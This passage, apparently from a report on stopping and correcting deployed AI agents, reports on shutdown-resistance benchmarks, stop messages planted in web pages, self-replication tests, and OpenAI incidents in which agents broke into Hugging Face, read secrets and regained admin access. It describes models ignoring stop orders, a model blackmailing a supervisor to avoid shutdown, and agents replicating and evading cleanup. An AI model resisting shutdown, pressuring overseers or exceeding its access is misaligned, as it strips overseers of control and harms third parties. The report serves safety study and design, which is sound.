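
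### Sixty-three thousand orders to stop

The newest test removes much of the doubt about who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut short recordings of agents doing programming jobs, added a request to shut down, and asked a model to respond as if it were the agent. The model's instructions named a trusted operator and let the model stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a separate program to check the operator's signature on the request.

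They tested seven models on 50 jobs from each of three collections. Two collections are standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third, SWE-chat, contains sessions that real developers recorded. With six wordings of the request and ten cutting points, that makes

7 × 50 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests

The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, or about 1,200 times in all. Failure rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, failed in no more than 0.3% of tests on any collection. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with published weights, failed in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench. In the developers' sessions, Qwen kept going after 18.2% of plain requests to stop immediately.

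Small rates matter more when an agent has helpers. If the furniture maker sends a stop order to twenty helper agents, and each ignores it with probability 0.3%, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty stop is

0.997²⁰ ≈ 94%

At 11.7% it is only about 8%.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with no operator's name or signature on the request, so it arrived as ordinary text. They then reversed the test by hiding a request to stop in files and search results that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore a planted request, because anyone could have written it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

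| Model | Kept going after a signed request | Kept going after an unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

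Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine stop requests when they were unsigned, but none when they were signed. It was also hard to stop with a planted request. This is roughly how a purchasing agent ought to behave, and it suggests that some apparent resistance is reasonable suspicion. Gemini was easy to stop with either a genuine or a planted request, so a supplier could halt it by putting a line of text in a price list. The signed and unsigned results aren't perfectly comparable, because the signed tests used ten cutting points for each job and wording and the unsigned tests used one.

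In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a request for a scheduled shutdown but postponed stopping because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. On SWE-bench, failures to stop became more common towards the end of a job, rising from 0.3% to 1.2%. A purchasing agent might similarly be hardest to interrupt when it has one item left to buy.

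On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop just issued the next command, without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of them, and should check instead whether the activity has stopped. On SWE-bench, about half the failures came with no stated reason. When models did give reasons, they often mentioned unfinished work or doubts about the request, though these may not be the real reasons.

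Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Two other models rated how likely each conversation was to be a test. The average scores were about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for the developers' sessions, about the same as for genuine conversations from a separate collection. The 1.4% failure rate on the developers' sessions is therefore a somewhat more believable guide to ordinary use, at least for programming.

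The test starts when the order arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues point out. Thorstad recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which the model did have a chance to influence the operator's decision. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was contrived, but it shows that signing orders can't protect the decision to stop an agent, because that decision is made before there is an order to sign.

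### Stop orders written into web pages

Someone without access to an agent can still leave a message where the agent will read it. The wholesaler could put a notice on its website telling unauthorised agents to leave. This would be an attractive way to reach agents running from published weights, because it needs no cooperation from the developer or the owner.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test how well a message on a web page can stop an agent. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful assignments, such as collecting people's personal details or spreading misinformation, and placed the message on the second page each agent visited. The models were Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6, and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. The main score was the share of agents that stopped as soon as they read the message,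 excluding those that had already refused the assignment.

Of four kinds of message, a text that software had refined by trial and error stopped the most agents, 47% on average. A handwritten order stopped 46%, a legal notice citing computer-crime statutes 23%, and a string of characters chosen by a mathematical search 4%. With the most effective combination of model and message, 98% of agents stopped.

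All these scores measure compliance, because the message can only persuade. When Lee and colleagues told some agents to ignore stop signals on web pages, the refined text stopped 16% of them instead of 57%, and the handwritten order stopped 8% instead of 63%. Without its safety training, Qwen still stopped for the refined text 39% of the time, but the legal notice had almost no effect on it. Compliance also varied about fivefold between models, from an average of 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma4.

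The figures are an upper limit as well, since every agent that got far enough was sure to see the message. On the open web,

chance of a stop = chance the agent reads the message × chance it complies

If only 60% of agents read the wholesaler's notice and 47% of those obey, the notice stops 28% of them.

Harmless agents also obey the messages. Agents using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of legitimate jobs when there was no message, 22% with the refined text, and under 1% with the handwritten order. Suppose ten of a thousand agents visiting the wholesaler are malicious. At GPT-5.2's rates, the refined text would stop about five of the ten and cause about 560 legitimate jobs to fail. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing this damage by placing messages only on sensitive pages, such as payments and account settings. They ran each combination once, so small differences between messages mean little.

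This kind of stop may also weaken as agents improve. Developers want agents to ignore orders in web pages because criminals write such orders too, but an agent that has learned to ignore them will also ignore the wholesaler's notice. The low scores for planted requests in the table above were good for the agent's security. A wholesaler can avoid this trade-off by refusing the agent's token, which works whether or not the agent reads the refusal.

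### The skills of copying

To keep running after losing its server or account, an agent would have to obtain the model's weights, find another machine, install itself there, and avoid being removed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench around these four abilities.

*RepliBench*, which has 86 tasks in 20 groups, concludes that the five models first tested posed no credible threat of copying themselves. They could rent cloud servers and take weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Scores rose quickly, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on eleven of the test groups, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. They were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker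 at installing copies and keeping them running.

UK AISI reasons that a model that can't do the component tasks in these tests probably can't copy itself unaided. A model that can do them might still fail to put them together. As scores rise, the tests stop providing good evidence that models can't copy themselves, but they don't provide equally strong evidence that models can. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. By late 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted.

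A rough calculation shows why putting the steps together matters. If each of the four steps succeeds with probability 60%, independently of the others, one attempt succeeds with probability

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

But an agent that can make ten separate attempts unnoticed has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. A monitor that catches failed attempts might therefore reduce the risk more than making the agent slightly less skilled would.

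In May 2026 Palisade published a test in which agents had to break into a machine, copy a model's weights onto it and start a working replica, which could then attack the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a success rate of about 5% with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 81% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude can't read its own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had it copy and launch Qwen's weights. The replica was therefore a different model continuing the same work.

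A hosted agent can't move its model elsewhere unless it or somebody else steals the weights, but it could conceivably set up a weaker successor with the same instructions. An agent that runs from published weights doesn't have this obstacle, because anyone can download another copy.

The main caveat, reported in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that Palisade deliberately made the machines vulnerable. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an agent spreading by itself. The researchers also told the agents to replicate, according to The Decoder, so the experiment tested whether agents could replicate, not whether they would try to unprompted.

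### Surviving outside the laboratory

After a copy starts, it still has to avoid being shut down. The owners of real machines notice strange activity, and cloud companies suspend customers who don't pay. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, but Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped them.

Even so, a defender who finds one copy may not have found them all. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. Whether the copies die out depends on two rates:

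new copies per copy = copies made per day × days before somebody removes it

If each copy makes a new one every 20 days and defenders remove it after ten days on average, it makes an average of half a new copy before removal. A hundred copies then dwindle to about one after seven generations. If defenders need 60 days, each copy makes three and the number grows. Palisade's laboratory rates help estimate how fast an agent could make copies, but not how fast real defenders would remove them.

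METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined the larger version of this problem in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). A large population of rogue agents would need model weights outside the developer's control, a steady income, computing power to buy with it, and a way to survive shutdown attempts. METR found no decisive barrier to any of these for sufficiently capable agents. This finding is about what might be possible, and it leaves open how capable the agents would have to be and why they would start replicating.

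Income may be the hardest of these to sustain. If the purchasing agent has $5,000 when it leaves the furniture maker and rents a server for $2 an hour, or $1,440 for 30 days, it can run for about three and a half months without earnings. If it earns $1,000 a month, it lasts nearly a year, and if it earns $1,440, it can continue indefinitely. The cloud company can stop it sooner by closing the account, but nobody can do so by cancelling a token.

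For agents, getting access to financial services is becoming a smaller obstacle than earning money. UK AISI examined more than 1,000 public software interfaces that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let agents make transactions, such as transfers and trades, instead of only reading data. But there is still little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs, and Spore.fun's agents can do so only while people want to buy the cryptocurrencies they issue.

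An agent that holds its own key in a secure enclave, as Hu and Fangting imagine, could keep control of its money even on a stranger's computer, although the stranger could still unplug the machine. A decentralised network, in which many independent hosts rent out computers, might let the agent restart on another machine if it had stored its data elsewhere and could recover its key on the new machine. To stop it, defenders would have to persuade or compel every suitable host to turn it away, or freeze its funds. No one could repair the agent by editing its instructions unless its designers had left a way for an authorised person to do so.

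An agent that evades a correction channel may still be unable to do its job. The purchasing agent has to fill a particular storeroom, and only a supplier can deliver the glue. A copy on a distant server may keep running after the stop, but it can't charge the company without the company's account. Losing a permission is a much weaker restraint on work that needs no particular partner, such as writing messages, searching for flaws in software, or making more copies.

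An agent also doesn't need to be good at escaping if the owner of its machine wants it to keep running. The escape skill that UK AISI and Palisade measure matters most when everyone who controls the machine wants the agent stopped.

### What each channel depends on

The table uses the four degrees of release from the beginning of the report: an agent that the developer hosts, one that a customer runs on rented servers, one that runs from published weights, and one without an operator. In the last column, "contact" means messages from whoever is entitled to correct the agent.

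| Channel | What has to stay true | Where it breaks | What evasion takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | The updater runs where the agent can't alter it, updates arrive, and the model follows them | Published weights, if the owner doesn't want updates. A customer can also block them on rented servers | Absence of contact is enough, unless the updater halts an agent that is out of date |
| Expiring credentials | Every service the agent needs checks the expiry date, and nobody renews by mistake | Agents without operators, if they hold their own money and accounts. Published weights, for work that uses no outside service | Skill, or a person who supplies other access. Absence of contact ends the permission |
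| Compute licences | The chip's meter is sound, and the agent can't use a chip that needs no licence | Published weights, once the model fits on unlicensed hardware | Skill, or an owner with another chip. Absence of contact stops the chip when its allowance runs out |
| Dead-man switches | The switch sits outside the agent's control and covers every copy | Published weights, if the owner leaves the switch out | Skill, or an owner who removes it. Absence of contact triggers the switch |

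Signed updates are the only channel that an agent can evade by doing nothing. If the network fails, an agent with the wrong aim keeps that aim because the update never arrives. A developer can remove this weakness by combining signed updates with expiring credentials, so that the agent's token expires unless its updater has recently confirmed that the agent is running the current version. An ordinary network failure would then also stop agents that were working well.

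Published weights appear in every row because they let someone willing to keep the agent running control the machine it runs on. For the first two degrees, by contrast, the developer or the cloud company can still stop the agent from outside, and a capable agent would have to defeat them or copy itself elsewhere. Current models mostly comply with a clear, signed order, and their ability to survive elsewhere is unproven. The second protection is probably the weaker one, because models have improved so fast at copying themselves in laboratory tests.

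### When all four have failed

An agent might in principle ignore orders, pay its own expenses, run on unlicensed chips and keep copies of itself on machines that nobody has listed. Defenders would then have to act on the infrastructure it shares with other users.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines three drastic measures. Governments could shut down the global internet, explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics and power grids below, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue agent or crowd it off the computers it was using. Vermeer doubts that the tools now available would work against an agent that had already spread around the world.

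No single authority can turn off the internet, and a copy of the agent on a disconnected machine would survive the shutdown. An electromagnetic pulse would cripple hospitals and water supplies along with data centres, and it might not disable well-shielded equipment. Both measures would also cut off the communications defenders need to coordinate a search. Unless the agent threatened a global catastrophe, they would do far more harm than the agent.

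For lesser cases, defenders can still use the slower methods they already use against malicious software: finding copies one at a time, warning the owners of infected machines, closing accounts and freezing funds. These methods don't need the agent's cooperation or a channel built beforehand, but they succeed only if defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. Vermeer's third option might speed up the search. However, a program that hunts agents across other people's computers would itself be a released agent, and its makers would have to decide, before releasing it, how to stop it.

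## Would a stop come in time and stop everything?

An agent that never tries to evade a stop can still do most of its damage before anyone orders the stop, and some more afterwards. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take for someone to give that order. In both cases the agents were in training or tests that OpenAI controlled, so the company could halt them at any time. The owner of a released agent may not be able to do that.

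### Nine days to find the culprit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July. Hugging Face itself ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

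The rest of the chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about odd activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, began stopping those tests, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. The first access to Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 on 11 July, the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, and the first stops at 17:37 that day:

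from break-in to alarm: 199.4 hours

from alarm to first stops: 5.6 hours

Noticing therefore took 97% of the 205 hours, and a faster off switch could have saved only part of the other 3%. The 205 hours cover several test runs, so a single agent may not have run that long. The last few hours still mattered, because in that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store, and one agent solved its assigned problem three minutes before the stops began.

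Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but testing resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet the next day.

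So OpenAI's equipment had detected something two weeks before the break-in, and the failure came at the next step, deciding whether to stop. Perez lists this as one of six ways a stop can fail, and gives the example of a pilot who continues an unstable approach when the rules require a go-around. Unlike the pilot, OpenAI's staff apparently had no rule that required a stop.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

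The other incident took longer to discover. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August, when it reviewed past training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a publicly listed email address.

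OpenAI therefore took at least 44 days to notice and 84 days to tell the people affected. The company says its model saw no personal health records. By August the test run had presumably ended long before, so a switch would have made no difference. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response was "not good enough". He said the company was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would now notify affected parties immediately.

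### A deadline for the decision

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule limits how long staff have to decide whether to pause suspicious activity. The company monitors a model's reasoning and tool use, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If OpenAI meets both targets, the agent stops within about an hour of detection.

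The new rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff knew which test had caused the alarm, but an alarm with a known cause can still be true. Under the rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false or pause the test.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically terminate an evaluation if the people paged don't respond within a short period. This is a dead-man switch in which a responder's reply takes the place of the heartbeat signal, so the evaluation would stop even if the engineer on call were asleep.

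According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is testing its own monitor against an incident it has already studied. The 27 June alarm came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent anything, so the earlier page would have helped only if the new pause rule had also been in force.

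A developer can monitor a model's reasoning only where it runs the model itself. Anyone running an agent from published weights can keep its reasoning private, so the first person to notice trouble may well be the victim, as happened at Hugging Face. The victim may have no power over the agent. Perez describes this as another way a stop can fail, because the person best placed to act lacks the permissions to do so. Escalators avoid this problem by having a red button that anyone nearby can press.

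### Stop buttons that stop one branch

A stop command works only if the agent's software carries it out. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Each offers some way to pause an agent for approval, cancel it, or give it a time limit. None of the six fully prevented a paused or cancelled agent from making further changes in the outside world.

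Suppose the purchasing agent decides in a single step to order glue, which needs the manager's approval, and to pay a delivery firm. The toolkit pauses the glue order and asks the manager to approve it, but the pause applies only to that branch of the work, so the payment goes through. By the time the manager rejects the whole plan, the firm has already been paid. Khan found this fault in all five toolkits that ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's opinion only after the tool has run.

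Cancellation had a similar gap. In all six toolkits, at least one kind of tool could finish its action after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled.

Khan tested how far the approval fault extends by generating 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did. Nobody can react fast enough to prevent the actions in the same step.

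Khan then let four language models plan the work. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), an action took effect while the agent was supposed to be waiting for a decision. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model, which always took one step at a time. He deliberately chose tasks likely to trigger the fault, so 18% is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in everyday use. On an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, models mostly made their changes one at a time, but GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of the 52 batches that included an action needing approval.

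Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action has to pass through. It holds an action until somebody decides on it, discards rejected actions, ignores repeats, and blocks anything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and each action took about a millisecond longer. Khan wrote both the tests and the remedy, and SoundGate can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

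A stop may also miss helper agents. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the guide to another agent toolkit, states that a cancellation affects only the top agent by default. A programmer has to add a setting for it to reach the helpers nested inside.

### Work that outlives its authority

Even a toolkit that stops an agent perfectly can't stop work the agent has already handed to someone else. Suppose the purchasing agent has reserved a drum of glue at the wholesaler, and on Monday a delivery firm accepts its request to confirm the purchase and collect the glue on Thursday. On Tuesday the company successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its token, and confirms that its program has exited. The delivery firm still confirms the purchase on Thursday, because it has already accepted the request and has no reason to check the token again.

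Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a case like this to show that cancellation, revocation and closing the program don't guarantee, even together, that an agent's authority has ended. They propose a cut and a fence. In the cut, the company records that the agent's authority has ended, and from then on nobody can issue new permissions under it. The fence, placed at every supplier, blocks any later action that relies on the old authority, including queued work.

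The suppliers then have to account for messages in transit between them. The wholesaler might report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the delivery firm might report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports would be true, but the purchase would still be in progress. Zhu and Wang therefore number each handover and match every message sent with a record of what happened to it.

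The result is one of three verdicts: the old authority can do nothing more, something is still live, or nobody can tell. A missing reply never counts as proof that the stop worked. If the delivery firm has no fence and won't show its queue, the verdict remains "nobody can tell". An expiry date on queued messages helps only if the firm enforces it.

Deleting everything the agent touched would be quicker, but it could stop legitimate work. For example, the accounts department may use the same helper to pay invoices. Zhu and Wang let the helper continue only if it has a separate, current permission and has formally switched its remaining work to that permission.

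They compared the measures by scheduling an action and then trying to stop it. Cancellation alone failed to stop it in both trials, and a cut without a fence failed in the only trial. With both a cut and a fence, the system refused the action in both trials. It also refused the action after a restart, and when a program with out-of-date records tried again. All 17 test cases came out as designed, but they ran on a local test system with no real wholesaler, bank or cloud service. Getting every supplier to install a fence is likely to be much harder than showing that fences work.

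OpenAI's clean-up shows how much agents can leave behind even on their developer's own machines. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first stops. Later agents can also use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in storage.

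Blocking an agent's access can't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but that would not erase the downloaded copies.

### Adding up the delays

The full delay has four parts:

total = noticing + deciding + revoking + leftover work

Suppose the furniture maker's fault begins with the order at eight o'clock on Monday evening, and that each night's order contains 40 litres of glue too many. The warehouse clerk counts the stock at nine the following Monday, 157 hours later, and finds 280 surplus litres. It takes until three that afternoon to reach the purchasing manager and then the administrator, who stops the heartbeat. The agent loses its authority within 40 seconds. But the wholesaler has already accepted two advance orders, each with another 40 litres too many,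 and ships the second one 48 hours later:

157 hours + 6 hours + 40 seconds + 48 hours ≈ 211 hours

By then the company has 360 litres too many. The table shows what it would gain by changing one part at a time.

| Change | Total delay | Surplus glue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211 hours | 360 litres |
| One-hour token in place of the heartbeat | 212 hours | 360 litres |
| Stock count every morning | 67 hours | 120 litres |
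| Wholesaler refuses queued orders after the stop | 163 hours | 280 litres |
| Daily count and refusal of queued orders | 19 hours | 40 litres |

The heartbeat hardly matters here, but a daily count, which needs no cryptography at all, prevents two-thirds of the surplus.

For a fast agent, revocation can instead account for most of the time it takes to stop it. If a monitor detects faulty code within ten seconds and triggers the stop automatically, a 40-second revocation delay makes up 80% of that time. The share falls to about 2% if a person takes the full 30 minutes to decide. The false stops caused by a very short heartbeat are therefore worth accepting mainly where software is allowed to make the decision.

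### What stop products can reach

The stop products on sale in 2026 mostly speed up revocation, and mostly for agents inside one organisation. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, for example, works on credentials that the customer manages, so it is unlikely to help with an agent that an employee has connected through a personal account, a supplier's agent that keeps sending wrong invoices, or a copy running on a stranger's machine. Khan's gate has the same limit, since an outsider has no reason to send an agent's actions through it.

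A more basic criticism is that the customer must first know which agent to stop. When the purchasing manager sees too much glue, the cause might be the purchasing agent, one of its twenty helpers, the stock database or a colleague. If the agent logs in under the manager's name, the wholesaler's records won't identify the cause. OpenAI took ten days to find the last version of its model, even though it had every record and every switch.

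One answer is to stop a whole category at once. OpenAI is developing tools that halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders needn't identify the individual agent at fault. The furniture maker could suspend all automated orders above a certain size until it has found the fault. This also stops agents that were working properly, which is harder to accept if the halt lasts a week rather than an afternoon, or if it affects a business that depends on the agents rather than a test laboratory.

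### Rehearsing the stop

A company can measure most of these delays in advance with a stand-down drill, in which staff stop a working agent on purpose. At the furniture maker, somebody could plant a harmless error, such as a nightly order for one extra box of labels, and record when anyone notices, when the administrator acts, and when the last box arrives. The drill should include a helper agent and an order already in the wholesaler's queue, because an ordinary test of the off switch would miss both. Staff can score the results using Zhu and Wang's three verdicts, counting any supplier that can't say whether it still holds an order as unresolved.

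The clerk should be able to start the drill, since the clerk is the most likely to see the glue. A pause that the clerk can trigger but only the manager can lift would work in the workshop like the red button on an escalator. Practice also makes stopping more routine. Staff who have halted the agent six times this year, and know the consequences, may be less likely to decide that an alarm doesn't require a halt.

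Passing a drill is fairly weak evidence, though. A stop that fails 22% of the time would still get through twelve independent monthly drills with probability

0.78¹² ≈ 5%

so a clean year doesn't rule out a rather unreliable switch. The company would learn more by making the drills harder, for instance by holding one at night, or while the administrator is on holiday, or just after a change of wholesaler.

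## How much of the one-shot burden does a channel remove?

The one-shot burden concerns how much risk of failure a developer can accept when it releases an agent. A developer that can't correct the agent afterwards, and wants a 99% chance of ending up with one that behaves well, can accept a 1% chance of failure. If it can recover from some failures and try again, it can accept a higher chance. How much higher depends mainly on whether the channel still works when the agent has gone wrong.

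### Second chances

A simple model shows how the two rates combine. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are invented.

A release succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the developer recovers with probability q, meaning that it stops the agent before any lasting harm, repairs it, and releases it again at the same odds. If the developer doesn't recover, it gets no further try. The chance of eventual success, S, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, recovering and succeeding later:

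S = p + (1 − p) × q × S

which rearranges to

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

Solving for 1 − p gives the highest failure rate per release that still meets the target:

tolerable failure rate = (1 − S) / (1 − Sq)

With no channel, q is zero and a target of 99% allows a failure rate of 1%. With a channel that recovers nine failures in ten, it allows

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2%

For each limit, the last column of the table gives the number of realistic trials in a row that the agent would have to pass before the developer could be 95% confident that its failure rate was within that limit.

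| Failures recovered | Tolerable failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 299 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 150 |
| 90% | 9.2% | 32 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 |

A channel that recovers half of all failures only doubles the tolerable failure rate. Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of q, the share of failures recovered, and these are also the hardest to prove.

The table uses a 1% chance of final failure as the acceptable limit, which is probably reasonable for the purchasing agent. If a final failure would be catastrophic and the limit is one in a million, a channel that recovers 90% of failures cuts the number of trials needed from about 3 million to about 300,000, which is still far more than anyone could realistically run. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification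 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical systems need, even when the software has backups.

### Faults that also resist repair

So far q has been the same for every failure. Suppose instead that 80% of failures are honest errors, such as misreading the stock database, and the developer recovers from 85.5% of them. In the other 20%, the agent also resists correction, perhaps by hiding its orders or buying through an account of its own, and the developer recovers from only 15%. The average is

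0.8 × 0.855 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.714

and the tolerable failure rate falls from 9.2% to about 3.4%. If every failure involves resistance, it is

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.15) ≈ 1.2%

which is almost no relief at all.

Out of 100 failures in the mixed case, the developer fails to recover from 11.6 honest errors and 17 cases of resistance. Resistance accounts for a fifth of all failures but nearly three-fifths of the unrecovered ones. If the developer recovered from every honest error and did no better against resistance, it could tolerate a failure rate of 5.6%. If it instead recovered from every case of resistance and did no better on honest errors, it could tolerate 8.0%.

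A developer is likely to run a drill with a planted mistake, such as the extra box of labels, which tests only recovery from an honest error. The drill would produce a figure near 85.5%, which the developer might mistake for the recovery rate for failures in general.

### One cause, two failures

Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure. A nuclear plant may have two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a single installation mistake can disable both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) sets four conditions for such an event: at least two components fail, or have a defect that would make them fail when needed; the failures occur close enough together to put the plant's task in doubt; they share one cause and something that links the components to it; and they lie within the components' own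 boundaries. The manual reports a general conclusion from risk studies that these events contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

A small overlap in the causes of failure can make two parts much more likely to fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest American figures. When a pump in a pair fails to start, there is about a 1.07% chance that both have failed from a shared cause. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 starts. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million starts. Shared causes raise that to about 21 times in a million.

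The overlap is about 1.5% for design failures, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris, although the figures for individual causes are less certain because they mix different kinds of equipment. The number of common-cause events at American plants also fell, from about 33 a year around 2000 to about three a year by 2017–2020. Shared failures can therefore become rare, but the NRC's database goes back to 1980, and agents are too new to have a comparable record.

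An agent with a bad goal might work against its correction channel, whereas a broken pump doesn't work against its partner. This is why, in the invented example, the channel fails in 29% of the cases where the agent fails, rather than 1%.

Software also shares faults when nobody intends it to. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the idea that several teams could write the same program separately and let the majority outvote any mistake. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether a radar reflection is a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every version on a million random test cases.

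Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. The researchers suspected that people working alone still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

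After supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that it had examined only whether the versions failed independently. That is also the only part of the experiment that matters for correction channels. It shows that multiplying the failure rates of backups together can make them look far more reliable than they are, though not that backups are useless.

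Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would, if they always failed on the same occasions.

Dung and Mai then checked seven ways of training or designing a safe model against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all inexpensive, but they share vulnerability to five of the conditions. For example, all three may fail if the model learns early to feign good behaviour, or if it generalises from its training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis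 exploratory.

Even so, it identifies a weakness in relying on a trained willingness to accept correction. A developer would normally train that willingness with the same methods, and often the same data, as the rest of the agent's behaviour. Palisade suspected that models resisted shutdown because their training rewarded finishing tasks more than following instructions. Training like that could make the furniture maker's agent both buy too much glue and be reluctant to stop.

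Dung and Mai left monitoring and governance controls out of their comparison, but call them promising because they work so differently from training. A less reliable safeguard can be the better choice if it fails on different occasions. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 10% of occasions. A backup that fails on the same 10% adds nothing, but one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons cuts joint failures to 3%.

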